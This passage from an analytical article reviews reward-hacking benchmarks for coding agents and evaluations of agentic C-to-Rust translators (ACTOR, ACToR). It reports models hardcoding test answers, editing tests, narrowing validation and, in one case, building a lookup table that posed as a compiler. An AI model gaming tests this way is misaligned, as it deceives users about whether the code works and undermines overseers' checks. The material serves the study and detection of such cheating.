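| EvilGenie, November 2025 | 154 hard programming-contest problems | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each in its developer's own coding agent | Hardcoded test answers or changes to the testing procedure | 0.7%, 2.1% and 0.7% on 145 clear problems; 44%, 33% and 22% on nine ambiguous ones |
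| ImpossibleBench, October 2025 | Contest problems and repairs to Python projects, with tests that contradict the instructions | Eight models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Any solution that passes | GPT-5: 2.9% on contest problems and 76% on repairs, with one altered test each |
| SpecBench, May 2026 | 30 programs, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel | GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and six other models | The gap between visible and hidden test scores | Gaps of up to 100 percentage points; deliberate exploits "rare" |

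*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave each agent ten minutes per problem and a folder where it could read and change every file, including the tests. Most of the problems have legitimate solutions, so the low rates on the clear problems are the closest guide to ordinary work. On the nine ambiguous problems, the tests reject some correct answers or contradict the problem statement. In one, any pair of numbers with a certain property should be correct, but for the input 1 the test accepts only the pair 20250126 and 1. An agent could hardly pass that test without copying the answer. Because there are only nine ambiguous problems, each case changes the rate on them by 11 percentage points.

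The rate also depends on what counts as cheating. Gabor and colleagues count "heuristic solutions" separately. One of these solved the problem properly for small inputs and printed 0 for every larger one, because 0 was probably the right answer to most of the tests. Claude Code submitted heuristic solutions to 20.7% of the clear problems, and including them would raise its rate from 2.1% to 22.8%. In a translation, printing 0 for large inputs would be a defect either way.

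Other measurements vary just as much. Gabor and colleagues cite METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found that OpenAI's o3 engaged in reward hacking in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. They also cite Anthropic's own test of Claude Sonnet 4, in which 5% of runs failed hidden tests and an automated classifier flagged 14%.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) detects cheating by giving agents tasks they cannot pass honestly. It takes existing tasks and either changes the expected result of one test or adds a test that contradicts another. The agents had instructions to follow the written specification, report faulty tests and leave the test files alone, so any pass meant that an agent had broken the rules. Claude models and the open model Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including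 special-casing.

GPT-5's 76% cheating rate comes from impossible tasks, where the tests and the specification disagreed, so it is not an estimate of how often GPT-5 would cheat on ordinary ones. Gabor and colleagues also point out that users would often want a wrong test corrected, although the instructions in this experiment forbade it.

*SpecBench* covers the most recent models in the table, but its result is the least direct measure of cheating, because a large gap may only mean that the hidden tests are harder. Based on a reading of some of the programs, the paper classifies most failures as missed edge cases or features that work separately but not together.

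### A compiler made of stored answers

*SpecBench* contains one extreme case of special-casing. An agent based on GPT-5.2-Codex, asked to write a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its submission recognized each of these programs and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

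Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent chose the table instead because it kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests. A translation loop that keeps the best of several candidates could select a table in the same way. The stored answers would be easy to get, because the original C program can supply the output for every test input in the loop.

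A large gap between visible and hidden test scores can also arise with no sign of cheating. SpecBench tested a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Rust under human supervision. The compiler had passed an established suite of more than 900 test programs, yet it scored 97.8% on SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. In nearly all the hidden failures, the compiler accepted an invalid C program. The established suite contained only valid programs, so no test during development had required the compiler to reject one.

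This is under-testing, and the 14.5-point gap is an imperfect measure even of that. About half of the hidden tests came from the established suite that had guided the compiler's development, so they were not held out for this program. The case still matters for translators because the Rust has to reproduce how the C program rejects bad input.

### Feedback, instructions and a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues also tested letting agents submit repeatedly with feedback on failed tests, as in a repair loop. This gives agents that have failed honestly more chances to try something else. It raised the average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks (repairs to Python projects) from 80% to 83%, and the average cheating rate on the impossible versions with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.

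The wording of the instructions made a larger difference. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions. When the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test instead of shaping the code to pass, the rate fell to 1%. The same change lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. The effect was much weaker on repairs to larger projects, where stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

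In another experiment, agents could end a task by asking for human review. This cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory repair tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

The two attempts at pocketpy follow the same pattern. One manager could declare failure and did, while the other lacked that option and narrowed the validation instead. Two runs are too few to show that removing the option caused the difference, especially since Reboot runs on a Claude model and the option helped least with Claude in the experiment. But an agent that cannot finish has few honest choices when the system accepts only a full pass.

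Tests and specification can conflict in translation too. In seven AdaTrans puzzles, the recorded answers differ from the C program's output. In Reboot, the translator can report a test as faulty, and the validator then compares the test with the C code and decides whether the test or the translation is wrong. In pocketpy, the translator reported a wrong variable name in a test, and the developer asked the validator to check it and correct the Rust copy if the mistake was real.

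In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits and kept most of the benefit of seeing them, though agents could still write special cases for the test inputs. Translators can avoid some of the performance loss from hiding every test by showing the agent some inputs and running the C program on others to create hidden tests.

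### Reading the code or running more inputs

Researchers disagree somewhat over how best to detect cheating. Gabor and colleagues compared held-out tests with language models that judged, from the problem and the submitted code, whether the code was a genuine attempt. On the clear problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes as judges, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. The researchers concluded that held-out tests added little.

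Across all three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test. Human reviewers classified seven as reward hacking, three as heuristic solutions and four as honest mistakes, such as a program that was too slow. Another three heuristic solutions passed both sets of tests. Some agents hardcoded only a few answers and failed even the visible tests, so comparing visible and held-out scores could not identify them.

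The evidence for the judges is weaker than their nearly perfect score suggests. The 308 submissions included only 12 confirmed cases of reward hacking. The researchers reviewed submissions that at least one method had flagged, spot-checked some of the others, and assumed the rest were legitimate. A case that every method missed would therefore count as a success for the judges.

The held-out tests in that comparison were also unusually weak, with at most ten per problem, all from a benchmark whose tests did not always cover the problem well. A translator can generate new inputs and run the C program on them to get the right answers. If a special-cased program is wrong on 1% of the generated inputs, ten random inputs would miss the error about 90% of the time, while a thousand would miss it about once in 23,000 tries. More inputs don't help if the program fails only on inputs that the generator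 cannot produce, like the empty input in Syzygy's case.

The two settings also differ in how they treat an honest mistake that fails a held-out test. It is a false alarm for a benchmark of reward hacking but a real defect for a translator. The Rust needs repair regardless of what the agent intended, so a judge that correctly classifies a wrong translation as an honest attempt has not helped the user much.

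Judges may also do worse on translations than on contest solutions, which are short. When Zhong and colleagues had language models review records of known cheating, the models caught 86 to 89% of cases on contest problems but only 42 to 65% on repairs to larger projects. Reboot's translations have between 6,784 and 24,348 lines of Rust. But a judge of translations can compare the Rust with the C, and a special case that appears only in the Rust is suspicious. No one has measured whether this makes up for the length of the code.

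Asking a model to review its own work is less promising. An appendix to *SpecBench* describes an earlier study by the same developers, in which agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. In 78.5% of cases, the code ran faster in an isolated test but brought no gain in real use. When agents reviewed their progress for reward hacking after each improvement, the rate fell to 59.1%. On a second set of ten optimization problems, the same reviews raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. Reviews at random steps helped on the first set at a frequency of 15% but not at 10% or 20%, which suggests that chance played a large part.

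Giving the agent more demanding tests is not enough either. In *SpecBench*, adding visible tests that combine several features cut the gap for a database from 35 points to 9, but a similar change raised the gap for the C compiler by 25 points. *SpecBench* suggests that such tests help when an agent can write the general solution and lacks only a reason to do so.

Reboot's cases show that each detection method misses some workarounds. A Rust program that calls the original C program will match it on every held-out input, because the test is comparing the C program with itself. A judge who reads the Rust should notice the call, and the Rust would fail on a machine without the C program. The removed tests and the narrowed validation leave no trace in the Rust, so a judge who sees only the code can't detect them, but a person who reruns the complete suite will see the failures.

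### Why there is no rate for C-to-Rust translation

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Hassnain gives a rate of deliberate special-casing in C-to-Rust translation. Hassnain studied only finished programs, which rarely show what the agent was trying to do.

Reboot's experiments include 15 attempts to translate an interpreter, counting the versions without feature reduction and the variant of mujs with old security flaws. Episodes described above occurred in three of them, but this count is not a reliable estimate of how often such episodes happen. The published record of interventions covers only the six main translations, and it omits problems that the agents noticed and corrected among themselves without involving the developer. The attempts also all used the same model and covered only a few programs, and both bypasses in pocketpy happened in a configuration that the developers expected to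 do worse.

Reward hacking rates from general coding cannot fill the gap. Gabor and colleagues report a rate of 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that Reboot uses, but their problems took ten minutes each and the model could solve most of them. Reboot's agents worked for days on programs that were sometimes too difficult for them, with instructions to continue until every test passed.

Wang and colleagues plan to release every agent's logs along with the translated programs, which may soon make a first estimate possible. Researchers could count how often the validator reported hardcoded results and check whether the translator then removed them. They could also trace the 276 failed validation tests to their causes in the Rust code and see whether any of the failures come from code written for a particular provided test.

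## Tests kept from the agent: Schesch and Ernst's ACTOR on the DARPA benchmark

Schesch and Ernst (2026), in *Agentic C to Rust translation*, evaluate their translator, ACTOR, with tests it never sees and so cannot delete or special-case. ACTOR writes its own tests while it works, and Schesch and Ernst then use the DARPA benchmark's tests to judge whether each translation is correct. ACTOR passes 325 of the benchmark's 338 cases, compared with 230 when it skips its own testing. But almost all of that gain comes from a single program, and Hassnain's re-test found defects in 26 translations that had counted as correct.

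### A translation step and a validation step

ACTOR consists of two prompts for an ordinary coding agent. The first instructs the agent to write Rust that produces byte-identical output and reproduces the C's bugs. The agent sees the whole project at once, decides how to divide the work, and corrects the Rust until it compiles.

The second prompt starts the validation step, in which an agent tests the new Rust against the C. For a library, the agent writes tests that load both versions, call the same functions with the same inputs and compare the results. It starts with low-level functions and works up to the ones that call them. The agent chooses the inputs, looks for the cause of any difference and repairs the Rust. Validation accounts for about 58% of the cost and time. Translating and validating the whole benchmark cost $93 with Kiro, one of three coding agents that Schesch and Ernst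 tried.

The inputs in the agent's own tests are loop inputs. The benchmark's tests are held out, because the agent works in a directory with only the C source and its build files. Schesch and Ernst do not say whether the agent could use the internet, where part of the benchmark was already public, but they report no sign that it looked up the tests.

Passing an agent's own tests means little without an outside check. In *ORBIT*, Farrukh, Palit and colleagues (2026) had a plain coding agent translate larger C projects. Its Rust compiled and passed its tests, but covered only 64.4% of the functions and 3.0% of the test cases.

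### What the TRACTOR benchmark measures

MIT Lincoln Laboratory built the benchmark to evaluate translators in DARPA's TRACTOR programme. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes two batteries of small programs and three larger projects. The first battery, B01, avoids features that are hard to express in safe Rust, such as dynamically allocated memory. The second, B02, adds many of those features and includes a few entries from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write code that hides what it does. Both batteries mix synthetic programs with "organic" ones taken from real projects.

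The larger projects are Perlin, which generates textures for computer graphics; SPHINCS+, which produces digital signatures; and a modified version of libgit2, a library for the Git version control system. Schesch and Ernst's 338 cases include everything except libgit2.

Each test has an input and an expected result, which can include printed output, error messages, a return code or the final state of a library. The laboratory's staff wrote the tests by hand or with help from a language model, and an automated check runs them on the C code to confirm the expected results. A translation counts as correct if it passes all of its tests. Okhravi and colleagues claim no equivalence beyond that and describe correctness as "bounded by the coverage of the test suite".

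Schesch and Ernst's scoring tool skips tests marked as triggering undefined behaviour. They attribute three of ACTOR's failures to undefined behaviour in the C code, including a write past the end of an array, so some tests that trigger it may not have been marked.

### One program that counts 128 times

Schesch and Ernst ran ACTOR with and without the validation step, and ran the rule-based translator c2rust for comparison. The ACTOR scores here are for Kiro:

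| Part of the benchmark | Cases | ACTOR without validation | ACTOR with validation | c2rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B01 | 123 | 121 | 123 | 123 |
| B02, synthetic | 42 | 31 | 31 | 38 |
| B02, organic | 44 | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Perlin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SPHINCS+ | 128 | 36 | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 338 | 230 | 325 | 204 |
| Total without SPHINCS+ | 210 | 194 | 197 | 204 |

SPHINCS+ is one C program of 6,611 lines, but a developer can build it in 128 configurations, with different hash functions and security settings. The benchmark counts each configuration as a separate case, so one mistake can make dozens of cases fail. For example, when Schesch and Ernst ran ACTOR with the coding agent Codex, 84 configurations failed because the Rust translation reproduced only one of the hash functions correctly.

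ACTOR passes 95 more cases with validation than without it, and 92 of those are configurations of SPHINCS+. If SPHINCS+ counted as one program that passes only when every configuration does, validation would raise the score from 194 to 198 out of 211, or from 92% to 94%. In the published totals, validation raises the score from 68% to 96%.

On the other 210 cases, validation adds three passes, which could be chance. ACTOR scored 203 on the same cases with Claude Code and 200 with Codex, and Schesch and Ernst dismiss as noise a difference of six cases in another experiment. Validation also could not have added many passes, because only 16 of the 210 cases failed without it. Eleven of those were synthetic B02 programs, where the score did not change.

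c2rust does better than ACTOR on these 210 cases, though more of its code is unsafe. It fails every configuration of SPHINCS+ because two of the C files declare the same function with different return types, and c2rust copies the conflict into the Rust.

The SPHINCS+ result shows that repairs based on an agent's own tests can carry over to tests it never saw. But the experiment cannot measure overfitting, because Schesch and Ernst do not report how the translations scored on the agent's own tests before and after repair. They also do not say whether both versions started from the same drafts.

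### Why a hash function is a strong test

SPHINCS+ builds its signatures from many calls to a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. In a good hash function, changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output. A mistake in the calculation has a similar effect, because each step scrambles the result of the one before. If the output has 256 bits, a wrong calculation has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing the right output.

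A random test usually misses the error in the calendar example, but a mistake in a hash function's main calculation shows up on almost every input. An agent therefore doesn't need to choose its test inputs carefully. Schesch and Ernst note that even simple tests fail unless the Rust carries out the same algorithm as the C.

This also makes a narrow repair like the exemption for 1900 difficult. Almost the only way to get one hash right without implementing the algorithm is to store the answer, which would fail on the next input. But the agent can't tell from a wrong hash which step went wrong. ACTOR's instruction to test low-level functions first helps, because the agent can then compare intermediate results.

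Even so, a hash comparison checks only the code that runs. ACTOR's translation with Claude Code failed 12 configurations because it copied only part of some data, such as the first 16 of 32 bytes. A configuration that needs only 16 bytes would not reveal this error. The benchmark has one test per configuration, and a test that only signed a message would not show whether the Rust rejects a forged signature.

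### Hidden from the agent but not from the developers

Schesch and Ernst acknowledge that they tuned ACTOR's prompts on the same programs they used to evaluate it. In the first attempt at translating SPHINCS+, the agent hard-coded a single hash function, which broke the other 127 configurations. They then added instructions on how to carry C build options over to Rust. They also added a warning after the agent gave a SPHINCS+ function the wrong external name.

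When ACTOR uses Claude Code, it passes 319 cases with the build instructions and 204 without them. The whole loss is in SPHINCS+, where passes fall from 116 to one. ACTOR passes 203 of the other 210 cases either way. The instructions are sensible advice for any program with many configurations, so they are not cheating. But we cannot tell from the SPHINCS+ score how ACTOR would have handled such a program if its developers had not watched it fail first.

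An earlier draft of the article, Schesch and Ernst's *Agentic translation of C to Rust*, reports a score of 80 out of 128 configurations for SPHINCS+, compared with 128 in the published version. The scores for the other 210 cases in the benchmark are the same in both versions, so the total rose by 48. The increase may come from better prompts or from a luckier run.

A program that the developers did not choose is a better test of the prompts. The TRACTOR team ran six new translators on libgit2, and Schesch and Ernst report that ACTOR was the only one whose result the team considered close to correct. They give no test score for that translation, so the result is stronger evidence that ACTOR did best among the six than that it is reliable.

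The released batteries and projects, including their tests, are now public. Future models may be trained on them, so it will be harder to treat these cases as held out in later evaluations.

### What the hidden tests missed

Hassnain re-tested 149 of ACTOR's 211 translations against the original C, counting SPHINCS+ as one. The 149 consisted of all 61 executable programs and 88 libraries whose functions take only simple values or strings. The re-test found 57 defects in 36 translations, and 26 of those translations had passed the hidden tests.

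About half of the 57 defects concern how the programs read numbers. C's `strtol` and `scanf` skip leading spaces, read as many digits as they can and stop at the first character that doesn't fit. Rust's standard `parse` method requires the entire string to be a number, so it returns an error for `" 12"`, which C reads as 12. Depending on the code around it, the Rust program might then print an error message, crash or use a default value.

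| Text to read as an integer | C | Rust `parse` | Rust `parse` after removing outer spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"12"` | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| `" 12"` | 12 | error | 12 |
| `"3.14"` | 3 | error | error |
| `"12abc"` | 12 | error | error |

The last column shows a repair a model might make after seeing `" 12"` as a counterexample. It corrects every number with extra spaces but leaves the other two differences, so it is also narrow. A general repair would follow C's rules for where a number starts and ends.

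Some users may prefer the stricter behaviour, and Schesch and Ernst consider the Rust output arguably better in two similar failures that the hidden tests did catch. But ACTOR's prompt specifies identical behaviour, and a script that pads numbers with spaces to align columns would stop working with the Rust version.

Of the 26 defective translations that passed, 14 differ from the original C only in how they read numbers. Another nine crash when part of the input is missing or is not valid UTF-8, the text encoding that Rust's strings require. An accented letter saved in an older encoding is enough to cause such a crash. The other three differ in how they print NaN ("not a number"), handle long lines or shift a negative number.

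The hidden tests compared results properly but lacked the inputs needed to expose some defects. ACTOR's files record 1,129 inputs that Hassnain could replay, about 18 for each executable. On these inputs, the re-test found defects only in translations that ACTOR had already counted as failures. If the released translations are the ones that produced the 197 passes on the 210 cases outside SPHINCS+, at most about 171 of the 210 are free of known defects. The true number may be lower, because 62 translations were not re-tested and Hassnain's harness caught only 42% of the planted bugs for certain.

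The 26 translations cannot be overfitted to the hidden tests, because the agent never saw those tests. They could be overfitted to the agent's own tests, but calling `parse` is the usual way to read a number in Rust, so many of the defects were probably in the first draft and went undetected by both the agent's tests and the hidden ones.

The two sets of tests may have missed the same errors. Schesch and Ernst acknowledge that the agent's tests mostly cover behaviour it has already identified in the C code. A model that fails to handle leading spaces in the Rust code will probably also fail to test for them. Language models also helped write some of the benchmark's tests, and hiding those tests from the agent does not make them more varied.

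### Wrong tests in CRUST-Bench

A held-out suite can also contain errors. *CRUST-Bench* (Khatry, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 C projects with Rust interfaces and tests. People adapted the tests from each project's C tests. Schesch and Ernst investigated ACTOR's translations that failed either these tests or ACTOR's own, and found errors in 13 of the 100 suites. They reported the errors to the benchmark's developers, who have since fixed them.

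Schesch and Ernst describe those 13 suites as impossible to satisfy in safe Rust. An agent repairing code against them would run out of attempts or, as in the experiments with contradictory tests, cheat. They excluded those 13 projects and evaluated ACTOR on the other 87. It passed 56 without access to the benchmark's tests, and 82 when it could use them for repair.

Schesch and Ernst examined the 26 projects that accounted for the extra passes and found translation errors in only five. In the other 21, they concluded that the test required something a translator could not work out from the C code. One of these, Simple_Config, prints a newline after each entry. The original C test ignores the newline, but the Rust test requires the text to match exactly without it. Even so, their section on limitations presents the 26 extra passes as a large benefit from better tests.

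A loop that runs this test pushes the model away from the C program's behavior, as the wrong recorded outputs in AdaTrans do. The model can pass by removing the newline, but the Rust then differs from the C on every entry.

If all 21 projects were like Simple_Config, access to the tests would have raised the benchmark score from 56 to 82 while lowering the number of translations that agree with the C on the tested behaviour from 77 to 61. The real effect is less clear. In a mathematics library, for example, the C passes its test, but only because it calculates more precisely than the Rust interface allows. Schesch and Ernst also ran the C in only some of the 26 projects, and their conclusion favours their own system.

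Other published gains on CRUST-Bench may have the same cause. *CRUST-Bench* reports that the score of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 15% to 37% after feedback from the compiler and from failed tests. Those figures predate the corrections, and the tests that guided the repairs were also used to compute the final score.

The benchmark results also differ between versions of the ACTOR article. The earlier draft excluded only five projects and reported 80 passes out of 95 without the benchmark's tests and 86 with them, a difference of six, compared with 26 in the published article. According to the draft, the agent received "test binaries" along with the Rust interfaces. The published article does not mention these binaries. If they revealed what the tests expected, the 80 passes were not a held-out result.

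ACTOR's validation step avoids wrong expected answers by taking every answer from the original C program. TRACTOR does the same for its benchmark by running each test on the C program. CRUST-Bench's tests are harder to check this way because they call Rust interfaces that the C program doesn't have, so someone would first have to write a harness to connect the tests to the C code.

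## An opponent that searches for disagreements: ACToR

ACToR uses two agents to translate C into Rust. One writes and repairs the Rust, and the other searches for inputs on which the two programs differ. Each such input becomes a test that the first agent must pass. Schesch and Ernst's ACTOR, a different system with almost the same name, has one agent both find and repair the differences. Li and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore and Amazon Web Services, first posted ACToR's design in October 2025 and later revised the paper with results from newer models. In the revised results, the translations of six small utilities passed 89.2% of a hidden test suite before the second agent began searching and 98.2% after ten rounds of search and repair.

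### From agreement on some inputs to agreement on all of them

Li and colleagues write the goal as IsEq(c, rs), which is true if the C program c and the Rust program rs behave the same on every input in U, the set of valid inputs (those on which the C does not violate memory safety). Behaviour includes printed output, error messages and changes to files. No practical tool can decide IsEq for ordinary programs. A system can only compute IsEq\*(c, rs, t), by running both programs on a single input t and checking whether they match.

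A translation passes a test set T if IsEq\*(c, rs, t) holds for every t in T. It is correct if the same holds for every t in U. T is small and U is usually infinite, so a translation can pass while the set

{t in U but not in T : IsEq\*(c, rs, t) is false}

still contains many inputs. The loop has to shrink this set without being able to list it.

One way to find disagreements is to keep drawing random inputs from U. Li and colleagues argue that this soon becomes inefficient, because the more tests a system has, the more likely a new one is to repeat behaviour already covered. In the calendar example, a random year has only a 3 in 400 chance of exposing the narrow repair. An opponent that reads the Rust code can see that 1900 is the only century year with an exemption and try 2100 straight away.

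Their definition of U is slightly too broad. Signed integer overflow is undefined in C but does not by itself violate memory safety, so U includes some inputs on which no Rust result can be called wrong.

### One round of the contest

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces imitations, another tries to tell them from real data, and training improves both. ACToR does not train its models. Only the Rust, the tests and the tools for finding tests change from round to round:

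1. The translator agent writes a Rust version and revises it until it passes 15 seed tests, which Li and colleagues wrote by hand for each program.
2. The discriminator agent reads the C and the current Rust, searches for inputs on which they differ, and adds three of them to the test set.
3. A conventional program checks the new tests. If they fail the checks, the discriminator tries again, up to a limit of three retries.
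4. The translator revises the Rust to pass every test collected so far. Another check confirms that the code compiles, contains no `unsafe` block and passes. If the translator runs out of retries, the loop continues with its latest version and keeps the failed tests in the set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for ten rounds, which gives up to 45 tests per program.

Old tests stay in the set, so a new repair that undoes an earlier one on any tested input will fail a test.

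The discriminator's main tool is a fuzzer that it can rewrite. For `fold`, a utility that wraps long lines, it first ran the fuzzer from the previous round and found nothing. It changed the fuzzer to cover other kinds of input and still found nothing, then changed it again and found four differences. Li and colleagues examined 127 edits to the fuzzers for ten programs. In 94 of them, the discriminator had decided that the current fuzzer was no longer productive and switched it to a different region of inputs. Another 22 followed up a difference that it had just found, and the other 11 were unrelated to the search, such as fixes to the fuzzer.

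A fixed generator, such as the one that never gave Syzygy an empty input, is not corrected this way. An agent that reads the C code and can edit the generator might notice the missing inputs.

ACToR stops after ten rounds, even if the discriminator is still finding differences, whereas FLOURINE continues until a search finds none. On the six utilities, the discriminator was apparently still finding them, because a later comparison uses 177 of its added tests out of a possible 180. The repairs made in the tenth round go into the final translation without another search for differences.

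### Checks on new tests, and files that agents cannot change

A search for disagreements also finds false ones, especially on inputs that trigger undefined behaviour in the C code. ACToR therefore requires each new test to have the right format and to run successfully on the C program. It also builds the C program in two ways, for example at different optimization levels, and rejects a test if the two builds give different results.

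This removes outputs that vary for reasons unrelated to the translation, along with some undefined behaviour. It is a weaker filter than Hassnain's, which also required a clean run under sanitizers. For example, a read past the end of an array can return the same stray byte in both builds. If a test with such a read passes the filter, the translator has to reproduce that byte to match the expected output.

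The paper's discriminator prompt requires the Rust to fail all three new tests, but the published algorithm accepts a batch if the Rust fails at least one. Read literally, the algorithm also adds the last batch to the test set when the retries run out, even if that batch failed the checks. An invalid test could then stay in the set for the rest of the run.

The agents work in one shared directory and communicate only through its files. The translator may change the Rust source, and the discriminator may change the tests. After each iteration, a controlling program restores every other file, including the C source and the build scripts, to its earlier state. This rule would not have protected the 21 tests that Reboot's validator removed from mujs, because editing the tests was part of the validator's job.

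An agent can still change files during its turn, even if they are restored afterwards. A translator that edited the comparison script would see false passes until the original was restored, and Li and colleagues do not say whether the final check of a turn runs before or after that happens. The rule also cannot prevent special-casing, because the translator has to be free to edit the Rust. The discriminator provides some protection against this, because it can read the Rust and, if it finds a table of stored answers, choose an input that is not in the table.

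### The reported scores

Li and colleagues used two sets of command-line programs. The smaller has six utilities, including `printf`, `join` and `csplit`, with 303 to 528 lines of C each. They wrote at least 60 further tests by hand for each of these programs and did not use them in the loop. They had no such tests for the larger set, which has 57 utilities from BSDCoreUtils, averaging 492 lines.

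The researchers compared ACToR with a "coverage baseline" that uses the same model, seed tests and schedule. The baseline's second agent adds tests that execute more lines of the C code, whereas ACToR's adds tests that the Rust fails. To compare the two without hand-written tests, the researchers ran each method's final Rust on the tests that the other method had added. Method A's relative pass rate is the share of method B's added tests on which A's Rust matches the C. Scoring A on its own tests would show little, since the loop has already revised the code to pass them.

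| Measurement | Programs | Compared score | ACToR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests written by hand | 6 | 89.2%, before the contest | 98.2% |
| Relative pass rate | 57 | 58.4%, coverage baseline | 95.1% |
| Relative pass rate at about equal cost | 6 | 75 of 177 (42.4%), coverage baseline | 425 of 447 (95.1%) |

ACToR can also start from another system's translation. When it started from the output of C2SaferRust, whose own tests did not run most functions, it raised the pass rate from 76.3% to 92.9%.

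These results come mainly from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the coding agent Claude Code. The benefit depends on the model. In the first version of the paper, the hidden-test score rose from 79.3% to 92.1% with Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code, but only from 84.1% to 86.8% with GPT-5 mini in a simpler agent.

### Why a test can execute a line and miss its error

The coverage baseline executed more lines of the C code than ACToR did, but its translations were less correct. Li and colleagues present this as evidence that adversarial tests are a better guide than coverage.

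To reveal a faulty line, a test has to run it with an input that makes it produce a wrong value, and that value has to reach something the harness compares. Line coverage records only whether the line ran. In C2SaferRust's test for `head`, the wrong output never reached the comparison.

A search guided by coverage can also stop too early, as the calendar function shows. If the whole C rule were written on one line, a test on the year 2024 would execute 100% of the function, and the first draft would pass it. The year 2100 exposes the error but executes no new line. The baseline's prompt instructs its agent to raise coverage with each batch of tests, so an agent following it would have no reason to add 2100. ACToR's discriminator has the opposite instruction, under which 2100 is a good test because the Rust fails on it.

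More coverage tests did not close the gap. When Li and colleagues extended the baseline from 10 to 25 rounds on the six utilities, its cost rose from $95 to $220, slightly more than ACToR's $211. Its translations passed less than 40% of ACToR's tests after ten rounds and 42.4% after 25.

### How much of the gap comes from harder tests

A relative pass rate compares scores on two different sets of tests. ACToR's discriminator looks for tests that a translation fails, while the baseline's agent looks for tests that reach new lines, most of which a correct or nearly correct translation will pass. Suppose two translations are equally good, and each fails 5% of the coverage tests and 40% of the adversarial ones. The cross-test would still score one at 95% and the other at 60%.

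The two versions of the paper suggest that this effect is large. With Sonnet 4, the baseline passed 75.0% of ACToR's tests on the 57 utilities. With Sonnet 4.5 and a revised implementation, it passed 58.4%. The discriminator probably found harder tests with the newer model, since that model is unlikely to have written much worse Rust.

An experiment on the six utilities allows a fairer comparison. Li and colleagues also ran ACToR without the fuzzer, leaving the discriminator to find differences by reading the code and trying inputs by hand. This gives a third set of tests, which neither the full system nor the coverage baseline had seen:

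| Translation by | Coverage baseline's tests | Tests from ACToR without the fuzzer | Tests from full ACToR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage baseline | its own | under 40% | under 40% |
| ACToR without the fuzzer | 90% | its own | 71% |
| Full ACToR | 94% | 73% | its own |

In the middle column, full ACToR scores 73% and the baseline less than 40% on the same unseen tests. This lead of at least 33 points shows that the adversarial method produces better translations of these programs. But ACToR scores 21 points lower on the adversarial tests than on the coverage tests. The cross-test on the 57 utilities, where ACToR leads by 37 points, therefore probably overstates the difference in quality, because only the baseline was run on the harder adversarial tests.

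The fuzzer makes little difference to the scores in this table. The two versions of ACToR score 73% and 71% on each other's tests, which is too close to rank them. The fuzzer lowered the cost from $240 to $211 because the agent needed fewer model calls to find differences.

The same table suggests that the final translations are less reliable than their hidden-test score of 98.2% implies. Full ACToR's translations also failed more than a quarter of the tests that a second opponent had found to break a different translation. As with the two versions of mujs, the easier suite missed much of what the harder one exposed.

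### Whether the loop overfits

The discriminator's tests become inputs to the loop as soon as the translator receives them, so the hand-written suite for the six utilities is the only one that no method used in its loop.

Li and colleagues scored the Rust on that suite at several points in a 20-round run. The score rose by 9 points over the first ten rounds. The next ten added 1.4 points and more than doubled the cost. The score would have stayed flat or fallen if the repairs had mostly been special cases or had regularly broken other behaviour, so the rise is evidence against harmful overfitting in this loop. Neither Reboot nor Hassnain's re-test includes a held-out score from both before and after feedback.

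It does not rule out narrow repairs. The suite has at least 360 tests across the six programs, so 9 points correspond to about 32 tests and 1.4 points to about five. The suite would not detect a repair that broke behaviour it doesn't test, and the overall score can rise even if some tests that passed early fail later. By round 20 the score was also close to 100%, so it could not rise much further even if the translations improved.

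The cross-tests show a gap that the hidden suite does not. Full ACToR passes most of its own added tests but only 73% of those from the version without the fuzzer, although the same model searched for both sets with the same aim. Part of this gap may be overfitting, since the translator saw only one of the two sets. Yet the revisions also seem to have helped on the unseen set. If ACToR's first drafts would have passed about 40% of those tests, as the coverage baseline nearly did, then the revisions cut the failure rate on them from 60% to 27%. Li and colleagues could check this by scoring the first drafts on the same tests.

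Three repeated runs averaged 97.0% on the hidden suite, with a deviation of 1.9 points. A gain of 9 points is well beyond that, but most of the differences between settings are not:

| Setting | Hidden-test score |
|---|---|
| Standard: 15 seed tests, 3 new tests per round, 10 rounds | 98.2% |
| 1 seed test | 94.9% |
| 1 new test per round | 94.7% |
| 5 new tests per round | 99.6% |

If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.9 × √2 ≈ 2.7 points, so the 3.3-point drop with a single seed test could be chance. Li and colleagues chose the standard setting partly from these scores, much as Schesch and Ernst tuned their prompts on their own benchmark programs. Li and colleagues' choice probably inflated their result very little, since they passed over a more expensive setting that scored higher.

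### Programs that ACToR has not faced

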